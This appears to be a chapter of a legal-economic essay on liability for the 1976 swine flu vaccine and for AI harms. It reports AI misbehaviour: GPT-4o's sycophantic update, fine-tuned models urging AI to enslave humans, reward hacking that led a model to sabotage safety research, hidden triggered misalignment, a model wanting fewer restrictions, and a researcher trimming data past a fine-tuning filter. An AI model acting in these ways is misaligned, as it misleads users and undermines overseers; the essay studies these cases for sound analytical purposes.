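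Ford never received an estimate of that chance. In July his officials told him that it was still unknown, although most specialists sensed that it was falling with each week without a case. By October the argument for having the vaccine available was still strong, but the argument for injecting it into healthy people was weaker. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, wanted the government to store it and start vaccinating only if the virus reappeared. The CDC objected that a new strain could spread across the country in less than two months, while vaccination would take two or three. Sabin's plan would have prevented the injuries of 1976, at the risk of starting too late in a real pandemic. His plan would also have been impossible if the makers had withdrawn completely, so such a withdrawal looks more like the loss of a valuable product than useful caution.

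The suppliers' reaction was also out of proportion to the harm the vaccine did. If every extra case of Guillain-Barré had led to an award of $200,000, as in *Reyes*, damages would have totaled $90 million, or $2 per dose. The makers put their production costs at about $39 million, or less than $1 per dose used. Liability would have more than tripled the cost of the vaccine, but the government was almost the only buyer and could have paid a higher price.

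The insurers could not price the risk of a much worse side effect or of claims for injuries the vaccine had not caused. They were right to worry about such claims. People filed almost 4,000, but the vaccine probably caused only about 450 cases of Guillain-Barré, though it may have caused some other injuries. The makers had little to gain from staying, because much of the benefit of vaccination goes to people whom the vaccinated would otherwise have infected.

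The episode is imperfect evidence of how liability affects activity levels, because the suppliers were also bargaining. They knew the president had publicly committed to the programme, so refusing to take part was likely to win them protection from liability. Some members of Congress suspected the insurers of exploiting the emergency to raise their rates. It was also unclear how much liability had discouraged vaccine production before 1976. One federal official pointed out that companies had been leaving the business for years for other reasons, and the National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) found that few people had tried to measure the problem.

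### The government as defendant

The government took over the makers' liability, which secured the vaccine and still left injured people with someone to sue. If it had simply given the makers immunity, many injured people would have received no compensation. The government was also, in principle, better placed than the makers to decide how many people to vaccinate, because it cared about protecting the whole public as well as the cost of injuries. But liability had little influence on that decision, because the health officials who planned the programme never estimated what claims might cost, and other departments would pay the legal bills in later years.

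The arrangement also gave the makers less reason to be careful, as full state liability did in the earlier example. The 1976 law tried to limit this problem by letting the government recover its costs from negligent makers. But GAO found that the makers had $230 million of cover against such recovery, and that the government had paid for all of it, with $10 million for self-insurance, to be returned if unspent, and $8.7 million for premiums. A negligent maker could therefore have cost the government a great deal before paying anything itself, although it might have faced higher premiums later. Makers had even less reason to take precautions that no court would have required, such as monitoring the first people vaccinated.

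Federal testing and purchasing rules made up for some of this. Parke-Davis, one of the four makers, produced about two million doses from the wrong strain of virus. The government refused to approve or pay for them, so the company had a financial reason to avoid such mistakes even without the threat of a lawsuit. GAO's *The Swine Flu Program* (1977) suggested that Congress consider full federal liability if the government went on testing every lot of vaccine. But such tests are designed to catch bad batches and would not reveal a rare side effect of a correctly made vaccine.

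Taking over liability can also discourage people from using a product. Sencer and Millar believe that the makers' demand for protection suggested to the public that something was wrong with the vaccine.

The United States has since set up permanent schemes that compensate people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault. The main one has paid about $4.8 billion since 1988, according to NDSU's *The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (NVICP) and Vaccine Manufacturer Liability* (2025). These schemes make people less dependent on lawsuits for compensation, but they do not by themselves give manufacturers a reason to look for safer vaccines.

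In 1976 the government could have left more of the risk with the makers. In July insurers had been willing, for a high fee, to cover the first $12.5 million of each company's losses, but too few backers would cover losses above that. The government could have taken over only those higher losses. But if damages had reached $90 million, divided equally among the four makers, each would have owed more than $12.5 million. A precaution that halved the harm would then have prevented $45 million in damages but saved the makers and their insurers only $5 million. If the makers had instead paid a fixed share of every claim, say 30 percent, the same precaution would have saved them $13.5 million. They would still have needed an upper limit to get insurance, but it could have been high enough that only a much worse side effect would have reached it.

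## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and a test that was not run

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace it for every user in about a day, whereas the swine flu vaccine could not be removed from someone who had received it. OpenAI replaced a version of ChatGPT this way in April 2025, after an update made the chatbot flatter people and agree with them too readily, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*. The problem became obvious within days of release, but a test beforehand would probably have revealed it.

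### Four days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched the early reactions and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

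Besides complimenting users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could affect users' mental health.

The cause lay in the last stage of training, in which a model writes responses, OpenAI scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds that score well. The score combines several signals, such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

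Before the launch, OpenAI reviewed the update in several ways:

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between versions, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt in use | Some found it slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
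| Sycophancy evaluation | How readily the model flatters or gives in | OpenAI had none in its launch process |

OpenAI also ran safety evaluations that could block a launch, but these dealt mostly with malicious users. The company therefore had to weigh favourable numbers against the unease of a few experienced testers. It relied on the numbers and launched the update, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

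People often like being agreed with, so the favourable result in the user trial should have slightly increased OpenAI's concern about sycophancy, but OpenAI treated it as a reason to launch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an update has a 20 percent chance of being sycophantic, and that a trial gives a favourable result 90 percent of the time if it is and 60 percent of the time if it isn't. A favourable result then raises the chance that the update is sycophantic to 27 percent.

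### Should OpenAI have run the test?

Researchers had been measuring sycophancy for years. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues tested five AI assistants, including two of OpenAI's. In one test, they asked for comments on a piece of writing, sometimes adding that the user liked or disliked it, and checked whether the comments changed. All five assistants were sycophantic. The team also found that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, so training a model on users' ratings can make it more sycophantic.

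OpenAI also knew of the risk. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not made that work part of its launch process.

A test aimed at sycophancy would have had a high detection probability. Suppose testers put 500 questions to the old version and 500 to the update, and count the flattering answers. If the rate has risen from 30 to 45 percent, they are almost certain to see it. If it has risen only to 35 percent, they will get a statistically convincing result about 40 percent of the time, but 2,000 questions for each version would raise that to about 90 percent. The swine flu vaccine's side effect was too rare for a trial to catch, but sycophancy appears in ordinary conversations,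 so a few thousand of them are enough. (The test would not show how many users come to serious harm as a result, which is a much rarer event.)

The test would probably have had a modest cost, too. Suppose it costs $100,000, including a short delay, the update has a 5 percent chance of being badly sycophantic, and finding out in time would prevent $10 million in harm and disruption. By the earlier formula, the test's expected benefit is $500,000 × *q*, which exceeds its cost if *q* is above 0.2.

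But a test helps only if a bad result can stop the launch. OpenAI already measured hallucination (making things up) and deception, but used the results more to track progress than to block launches. A bad sycophancy score might not have stopped the launch, just as the testers' unease did not. After the rollback, the company said it would add sycophancy tests and allow problems of this kind to stop a launch.

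Under *Borel*, which holds a manufacturer to the knowledge of an expert in its field, a court could reasonably find that OpenAI should have run the test and acted on the result. OpenAI's best reply would be that this is hindsight, because a developer could check each update for hundreds of kinds of bad behaviour, and an injured person will always name the one that caused the injury. At $100,000 each, 300 tests would cost $30 million per update. That argument would be persuasive for an obscure behaviour, but sycophancy was a familiar one, and the update had just introduced a reward for pleasing people. A plaintiff would also have to prove that the update caused an injury in the few days before OpenAI withdrew it.

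### Raine v. OpenAI

The best-known lawsuit over ChatGPT concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide on 11 April 2025, thirteen days before the update's release began. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* includes claims of strict product liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn.

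The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide, and that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", a phrase quoted in National Law Review's *The Dark Side of AI* (2025). According to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, they blame "heightened sycophancy" in GPT-4o's original design and allege that OpenAI launched the model knowing that such features would endanger minors. If they are right, OpenAI needed no further research to discover the danger. Its admissions about the April update don't settle these claims, because they concern a later version of the model.

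OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for self-harm for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also listed misuse and "unforeseeable use" among the possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. These arguments concern what caused the death and how Raine used the chatbot, not whether a test could have revealed how the model would behave.

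The argument that the use was unforeseeable may be hard to sustain if it refers to the subject of the conversations. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that it tests how its models answer questions about suicide, so by then it evidently expected such questions. But it also said that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, when this had not been a primary focus. A court may therefore have to decide what OpenAI should have foreseen at several dates between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and Raine's death.

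In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI in California's state courts (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026), and the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists *Raine* among them. By 1 December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco had 33 coordinated suits before him (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general had sued the company separately in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

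A central question in the California cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability law. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out that courts have usually treated software as a service. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was a product and was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. If the courts decide that ChatGPT is a service, the families can still claim negligence, and the dispute will depend on what OpenAI knew or should have found out.

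### Why a maker may put off a recall

OpenAI withdrew its update four days after starting to release it. Makers of physical products are often much slower to recall them, and liability may be part of the reason. Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, argued that the public treats a recall as a confession. A recall prevents future injuries but also prompts earlier buyers to sue, including some whose injuries had another cause. When Bayer recalled its cholesterol drug Baycol in 2001, nobody had yet sued over it, although the label already carried a warning. Within a year there were almost 15,000 lawsuits.

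An example with invented numbers shows the effect. A maker learns that its product has a 0.5 probability of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, each month's customers suffer illness costing 100, of which the product causes 80. Another month of sales is worth 30 but would do expected harm of 40, so the maker should recall the product.

Suppose the maker is strictly liable and has already sold the product for two months. If it keeps selling for a third month, it expects to pay 0.5 × 80 × 3 = 120 in damages and gain 30 from the sales, for a net cost of 90. If it recalls the product, everyone who fell ill in the first two months sues and wins, so it expects to pay 0.5 × 100 × 2 = 100, and it therefore keeps selling. If the product had been on sale for only three days, or a tenth of a month, a recall would cost 5 and selling for another month would cost a net 14, so the maker would recall it.

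In general, let *v* be the value of continued sales, *d* the probability that the product is dangerous, *H* the cost of the illness among future customers, *π* the share of that cost that the product causes, and *α* the ratio of past sales to future ones. A recall is socially worthwhile if *v* is below *dπH*, but the maker recalls the product only if *v* is below *dH*[*π* − *α*(1 − *π*)]. The gap between these two thresholds widens as *α* grows, so the maker becomes less likely to recall a product the longer it has been on sale.

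The maker also has less reason to investigate. In the two-month case, a perfect study would be worth 15 to society, because half the time it would show that the product is safe and can stay on sale. It would be worth only 5 to the maker, so the maker would refuse to pay 10 for it. Ben-Shahar concludes that the New Jersey Supreme Court was wrong in *Beshada* to expect liability for dangers discovered after sale to encourage safety research. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, has a similar worry about AI developers.

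Ben-Shahar proposes reducing what a maker owes for past sales once it recalls a product. In the example, cutting that liability from 100 to 80 per month of sales would restore the right incentive. He admits that consumers would lose more in compensation than they gained in safety, at least before any fall in prices. A federal rule of evidence already provides a milder remedy by stopping injured people from using a later safety measure to prove that a product was defective. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court declined to apply the state's version to strict product liability. It is also unclear how far such rules protect a company's published explanation of what went wrong.

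The problem should be smaller for a hosted model. The April update had been in use for only a few days, so it had few past "sales", and users could immediately return to the previous version, so withdrawing it meant giving up little. The flattery was also already public knowledge, so the developer had less to admit. One quick withdrawal under these conditions doesn't show that a developer would act as quickly on a danger that only its own staff had noticed.

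OpenAI did not entirely escape the confession effect. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes its first post about the update as an admission that GPT-4o gave "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses. If courts accept such evidence about earlier versions of the model, a developer that explains a four-day mistake may expose itself to claims covering a year or more. The developer could still withdraw the update promptly, but it would have a reason to say less about why, so other developers would learn less from the mistake.

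### Releasing first and withdrawing later

OpenAI concluded that its tests will never catch everything and that real use helps reveal subtle problems. Up to a point, being able to withdraw a model quickly makes testing it before release less valuable. Suppose a perfect test costs 4, and an update has a 0.2 probability of a flaw that does harm of 10 a day. If the developer always notices the flaw and withdraws the update after one day, the expected harm without the test is 2, so the test isn't worth running. If withdrawal takes four days, the expected harm is 8, and the test is worth running.

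But the developer has to notice the flaw before it can withdraw anything. Suppose it notices within a day three times in four, and otherwise only after 100 days. The expected harm is then 51.5, almost all of it from the cases where the developer notices late. Sycophancy can be hard to notice because the people it affects may enjoy it. The April version was so exaggerated that users complained, but a milder version might have kept getting good ratings. OpenAI's small user trial was in effect a staged release, and it gave false reassurance because it measured users' approval.

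A hosted model also reaches many people before anyone can react. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had done something seriously harmful because of the update, that would have been 500 people, and restoring the old version would not have helped them.

Being able to withdraw a model quickly is therefore a poor excuse for skipping a cheap test for a familiar danger, as OpenAI did. It is a better argument for releasing a model that may have flaws nobody knows how to test for, provided that the developer watches closely for harm and the harm appears quickly. Under strict liability, the developer would decide how to combine testing and monitoring, while under negligence a court would judge that decision. Under either rule, the developer would pay for only part of the harm, because few people would sue over a quarrel or a rash decision that a flattering chatbot had encouraged,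 and fewer still could prove that the chatbot caused it.

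## Emergent misalignment, a hazard found by accident

Sycophancy was a familiar danger when OpenAI released its April 2025 update. Two months earlier, researchers had reported a danger that hardly anyone seems to have thought of. They gave a chatbot model extra training only in writing unsafe computer code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. A misaligned model behaves in harmful ways its developer did not intend.

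### The experiment

The fullest account is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), which Nature published eleven months after the first preprint. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time.

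The team then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. About 20 percent were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised the Nazis or recommended crimes. On a larger set of questions, the rate was 5.9 percent, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). On the eight questions, the rate rose to about 50 percent with the newer GPT-4.1, while the smaller GPT-4o mini showed almost no effect unless the question asked for code.

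The team varied the training data to find out what mattered:

| Training examples | Result |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Misaligned answers on many subjects |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| Insecure code that the user asked for, for instance to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Obeying harmful requests | The model obeyed such requests but was not broadly malicious |
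| Number sequences written by a model told to be evil | Misaligned answers, mostly to questions laid out like the training data |

Training on the same insecure code caused almost no misalignment when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code. Betley and his colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind an answer as well as from its content.

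### An accident that few expected

Jan Betley describes the accidental discovery in *Finding Emergent Misalignment*. He was studying whether a model trained in some behaviour can describe that behaviour. OpenAI's fine-tuning service had earlier rejected his training file of insecure code, and accepted it only after he removed the examples that looked most suspicious. Then, for no reason he can recall, he asked the model how well it was aligned with human values, and it gave itself a surprisingly low score.

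His colleague Anna Sztyber-Betley suggested testing this with a request for a weapon recipe, which the model refused. They then asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, and eventually got a clearly misaligned answer. The published study's version of that question gets such answers only about 5 percent of the time, so someone who asked it ten times would have had a 40 percent chance of seeing one. Betley also notes that the effect is very weak with 2,000 examples instead of 6,000. A stricter filter at OpenAI might have hidden the effect.

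Courts usually have to reconstruct what experts would have expected, but here the researchers asked colleagues who did not know the results. They gave these colleagues a long list of possible findings and asked how surprising each would be. The colleagues rated the real findings as highly surprising, according to the announcement quoted in Zvi's *On Emergent Misalignment*. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who supervised the research, calls the exercise "a little survey" and says he knows of no theory that had predicted the effect. Neither account gives the number of people surveyed, so the survey is modest evidence, though still better than later claims that the result was obvious.

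According to the *Peer Review File*, one of Nature's referees made a more serious version of that claim. The referee thought the result unsurprising because a 2024 paper had found a single direction in a model's internal activity that controls whether it refuses requests, and narrow training could disturb that direction and so weaken refusals everywhere. Another referee found the result "very surprising". Betley's team replied to the first referee that their models mostly still refused harmful requests and gave malicious answers to innocent ones. The reply is convincing, because the weapon request was a reasonable test for the danger already known, and the model passed it.

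### What later research found

Other researchers soon reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and wrong answers to mathematics questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested eight kinds of bad advice and found that each produced broad misalignment. They also produced it by giving high scores to incorrect answers during reinforcement learning, the kind of training that went wrong in the April update.

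They argue that a model learns to imitate many characters from the text it first trains on, and that narrow training in bad answers brings out a villainous one. They compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature linked to toxic characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* adds that bad-advice training also weakens features linked to the helpful assistant, and that restoring one of these brought misalignment below 1 percent. These results are good evidence about which features control the behaviour, but they do not fully explain why such narrow training affects those features. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes this as an open question.

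The work on features also produced a possible early warning, because the toxic feature sometimes became more active before a model's answers showed any misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

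The effect is less uniform than the first results suggested. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it appeared consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Stopping training early usually avoided the effect and kept more than 90 percent of the skill being taught, although Betley's team had doubted that this would work. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that seemingly minor properties of the training data, such as the length of the answers, strongly affected the results. A developer therefore can't assume that another developer's results, good or bad, apply to its own model.

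In the OpenAI experiments, 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment produced by insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that such repairs can hide the problem. After training on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of the standard questions, even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code. The rate was 25 percent when the questions asked for answers in a format that resembled code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered normally when users said they were bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

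### Does it arise in ordinary training?

*Reward hacking*, in which a model in reinforcement learning finds a way to pass the tests without doing the task, is a more realistic worry than training on thousands of pieces of sabotaged code, which no sensible company would do deliberately to a product. Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a Claude model something close to its normal training but included some coding tasks that the model could cheat on. As the model learned to cheat, it also became broadly misaligned and tried to sabotage safety research.

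*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced this in an open model, using 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. Misalignment rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case largely prevented the broader misalignment, though the paper cites another replication in which this remedy had no measurable benefit. OpenAI's earlier experiment with reward hacking on real coding tasks found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. A realistic fault in training can therefore cause the effect, though how often it does in practice is uncertain.

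A milder form appeared in models that developers were already using. Developers keep *helpful-only* versions of their models, which lack the usual refusals, to measure dangerous abilities. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that one such version of Claude Sonnet 4 was occasionally misaligned, mostly in expressing a wish for fewer restrictions. Evans says Anthropic had not intended or realised this. The public never used these models, but Anthropic used them in developing others.

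### Which date should a court use?

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to help its customers with their computers, without noticing that much of the training data is bad code. The finished assistant urges a customer to do something dangerous, and he is hurt. Whether the company should have known depends on when it released the assistant:

| Date | What happened | What a careful company could be expected to do afterwards |
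|---|---|---|
| About the end of 2024 | Betley's team saw the first malicious answers | Nothing new, because the finding was private |
| February 2025 | The team released its preprint | Ask a fine-tuned model questions unrelated to its task |
| June 2025 | OpenAI published its follow-up | Do the same after other kinds of training on bad answers |
| January 2026 | Nature published the study | No new test, but doubting the effect became harder |
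| April 2026 | Dubiński and colleagues reported hidden misalignment | Also ask questions that resemble the training data |

February 2025 seems the best starting point, with a few weeks for the company to read the preprint and run the test. Waiting for peer review would be reasonable if checking were expensive, but the main test consists of eight questions. Suppose that asking each one 100 times costs $1,000 including staff time and detects the problem, if it exists, with probability *q* = 0.9, and that detecting it would prevent $1 million in harm. By the earlier formula, the test is worth running if the chance of a problem is above about 0.1 percent, so even a company that strongly doubted the preprint would have good reason to check. A large developer could hardly claim ignorance after 18 June, the date of OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

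A small business that fine-tunes a model through a developer's service has a better excuse, since it may have nobody who reads AI research. The developer could run the test for all its customers, probably more cheaply than they could themselves.

The date also changes what counts as a good test. A company that got a clean result on the eight questions in 2025 could fairly claim to have taken care. By mid-2026, the same result would be much weaker evidence of care, because researchers had published ways for a model to pass those questions and still be misaligned.

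The question is harder under European law for releases before February 2025, but the development risks defence should probably succeed. The tools for finding the effect already existed, and the team had adapted its coding tasks from earlier research, which counts against the defence. However, nobody had a reason to combine those tools in this way, and the defence would protect hardly anyone if courts treated every discovery made with existing tools as already possible.

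As in the blood case, the defence could still fail if the hazard is described broadly. Researchers already knew that fine-tuning on unsafe data could make a model less safe, as the sceptical referee pointed out. But that knowledge mainly concerned models that obey harmful requests, and it would not have led a company to test its model with questions about boredom or dinner parties.

### Could a broader search have found it earlier?

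The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, so a developer who examined only that model, however thoroughly, would probably have missed the effect. To find it, the developer would have had to try many unusual kinds of training and check each resulting model for anything odd.

With AI, the second step now takes much less human effort. Jose and Stastny used Petri, an automated auditor in which one model holds long conversations with the model under test and another grades them. Petri comes with 173 starting scenarios and 38 kinds of behaviour to grade. People still have to choose these, so Petri is best at finding variations on familiar worries. But it can follow up a strange answer as Betley and Sztyber-Betley did, and it doesn't need a researcher with free time to do so.

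Asking many questions also helps auditors find hidden triggers. Suppose one in 200 of an auditor's questions mentions the sea, and the model trained on fish recipes gives a malicious answer to one in 20 of those. An audit of 12,000 questions then has about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one malicious answer. A computer can run that many conversations far more easily than a person can, though a rarer trigger would need far more questions. Evans similarly thinks that very varied testing might at least arouse suspicion, which researchers could then investigate.

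Some evidence suggests that broad examination works. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family Anthropic assessed for misalignment during training, and that several problems surfaced. OpenAI's fine-tuning service, by contrast, screened Betley's training file for content OpenAI had reason to expect. An audit of the finished model might have caught what the screening missed. A developer could have offered such an audit as a general precaution before anyone had heard of emergent misalignment, though its chance of success is hard to estimate even in hindsight.

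### Why liability rewards the search poorly

The people who found emergent misalignment had no product of their own to protect. Several worked for nonprofits or universities. An Open Philanthropy grant supported two of them, and OpenAI provided free computing. The team published its data and code, and researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic built on the result.

A company considering such a search faces the shared-benefit problem described earlier for ordinary tests, and negligence law makes it worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each risk causing $10 million of harm through a hazard nobody has thought of. A broad search costs $2 million and has a 10 percent chance of finding the hazard. Once somebody publishes the finding, each developer can prevent its share of the harm for $1 million. A successful search then saves $9 million for each developer and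 its users, or $45 million in all. With a 10 percent chance of success, the search has an expected benefit of $4.5 million.

| | Expected benefit of the search | Worth paying 2? |
|---|---|---|
| All five developers and the public | 4.5 | Yes |
| One developer under strict liability | 0.9 | No |
| One developer under negligence | −0.1 | No |

Under strict liability, the developer that searches gains only its own share of the saving. Under negligence it owes nothing while the hazard is unforeseeable, and the discovery only obliges it to spend 1 on the precaution, so the benefit is slightly negative. (A developer may still have other reasons to search, such as its reputation or a wish to build a better model.)

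The developer could keep the finding to itself, but then its rivals' users would stay exposed to the hazard. If it publishes, courts can expect every developer to act on the finding. Negligence law therefore does much more to get developers to act on a discovery than to fund the research behind it.

The five developers could also share the cost of the search. Each would pay 0.4, which under strict liability is less than the 0.9 it expects to save, though each would prefer to let the other four pay. Under negligence even a free search would leave them slightly worse off, so someone else, such as a government or a charity, would have to fund it, or insurers would have to require it.

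## Claude Mythos Preview and the forecasting of new capabilities

Hardly anyone had thought of emergent misalignment before researchers found it. By contrast, people had long worried that AI models would learn to break into computers, and by 2026 developers and governments routinely tested for this skill. Even so, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic tested early that year, was better at it than past progress had suggested, and Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public.

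### What the tests found

Most software contains flaws that its makers don't know about. An attacker has to find such a flaw and then develop an *exploit*, a working way to use it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

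Anthropic attributes these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model had no special training in security tasks. A developer can therefore produce a dangerous skill as a by-product of making a model better at ordinary programming.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests, which it describes in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some results from Anthropic and AISI were:

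| Test | Earlier models | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing 1,507 known flaws from a description (Anthropic) | 67% for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best | 83% |
| Expert-level security tasks (AISI) | None completed before April 2025 | 73% |
| Simulated 32-step attack on a company network (AISI) | At best 16 steps on average, never completed | 22 steps on average, completed in 3 of 10 attempts |

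The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against a well-protected company. The results could also understate the model's ability. Its scores were still rising at the largest computing budget AISI tried. A later version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and it also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. The detection probability *q* of such a test therefore depends on how much effort the testers put in, and a poor score is weak evidence that a model lacks a skill.

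Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a clear jump in the model's ability to develop exploits. It was less conclusive about the model's ability to find flaws, because Anthropic's partners were also spending much more on looking for them. The model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program whose maintainers had already used other AI tools.

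### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether anyone can predict such jumps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that some abilities were missing from small language models but appeared abruptly in large ones, and could not be predicted from the small models' results. They called these abilities *emergent*. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests.

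Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them. A model that gets each step right 70 percent of the time will complete the task about 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent per step it completes the task 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step, 90 percent of the time. A researcher who scored only finished tasks would see a sudden jump, but could have seen steady improvement by scoring each step.

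The 2023 reply is useful to forecasters deciding what to measure, but it doesn't make the jumps less dangerous. An attacker who completes nine steps out of ten may gain nothing, so the harm depends largely on finished attacks. In AISI's simulation, the average number of steps completed rose from 16 to 22, which looks like moderate progress, but finished attacks rose from none to three in ten attempts.

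Choosing a smoother measure doesn't always make performance predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed earlier attempts to predict large models' performance on particular tasks from smaller models' training results. The standard straight-line relationship fitted closely in only 39 percent of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

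Later studies were more successful. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted accuracy on several popular tests directly from the training budget. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's later scores from its earlier ones. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard curve. But the largest model in the first study had 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and both studies predicted scores on tests that already existed. Even when the average error is small, the prediction for the one skill that matters can be far off.

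### How far off were the forecasts?

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) included a forecast of hacking skills. Its method used a model's release date to predict how highly people would rate it in general conversation, then used that rating to predict its test scores. On past data, the typical error was about 10 percentage points. For January 2026, the paper predicted that the best models would solve 66 percent of Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles.

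By April, Mythos Preview had solved all 35 puzzles Anthropic gave it, in every attempt. The later date and the five omitted puzzles may explain some of the difference. Pimpale and colleagues had also warned that their forecast might be too low, because it didn't include recent gains from giving models more computing time to work on a problem.

AISI has repeatedly had to revise its estimates of how fast AI cyber capability is advancing. It measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with 80 percent success, counted in an expert's working time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, or almost tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which is almost a sixfold increase in a year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded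 both trends. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend in exploit development, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months.

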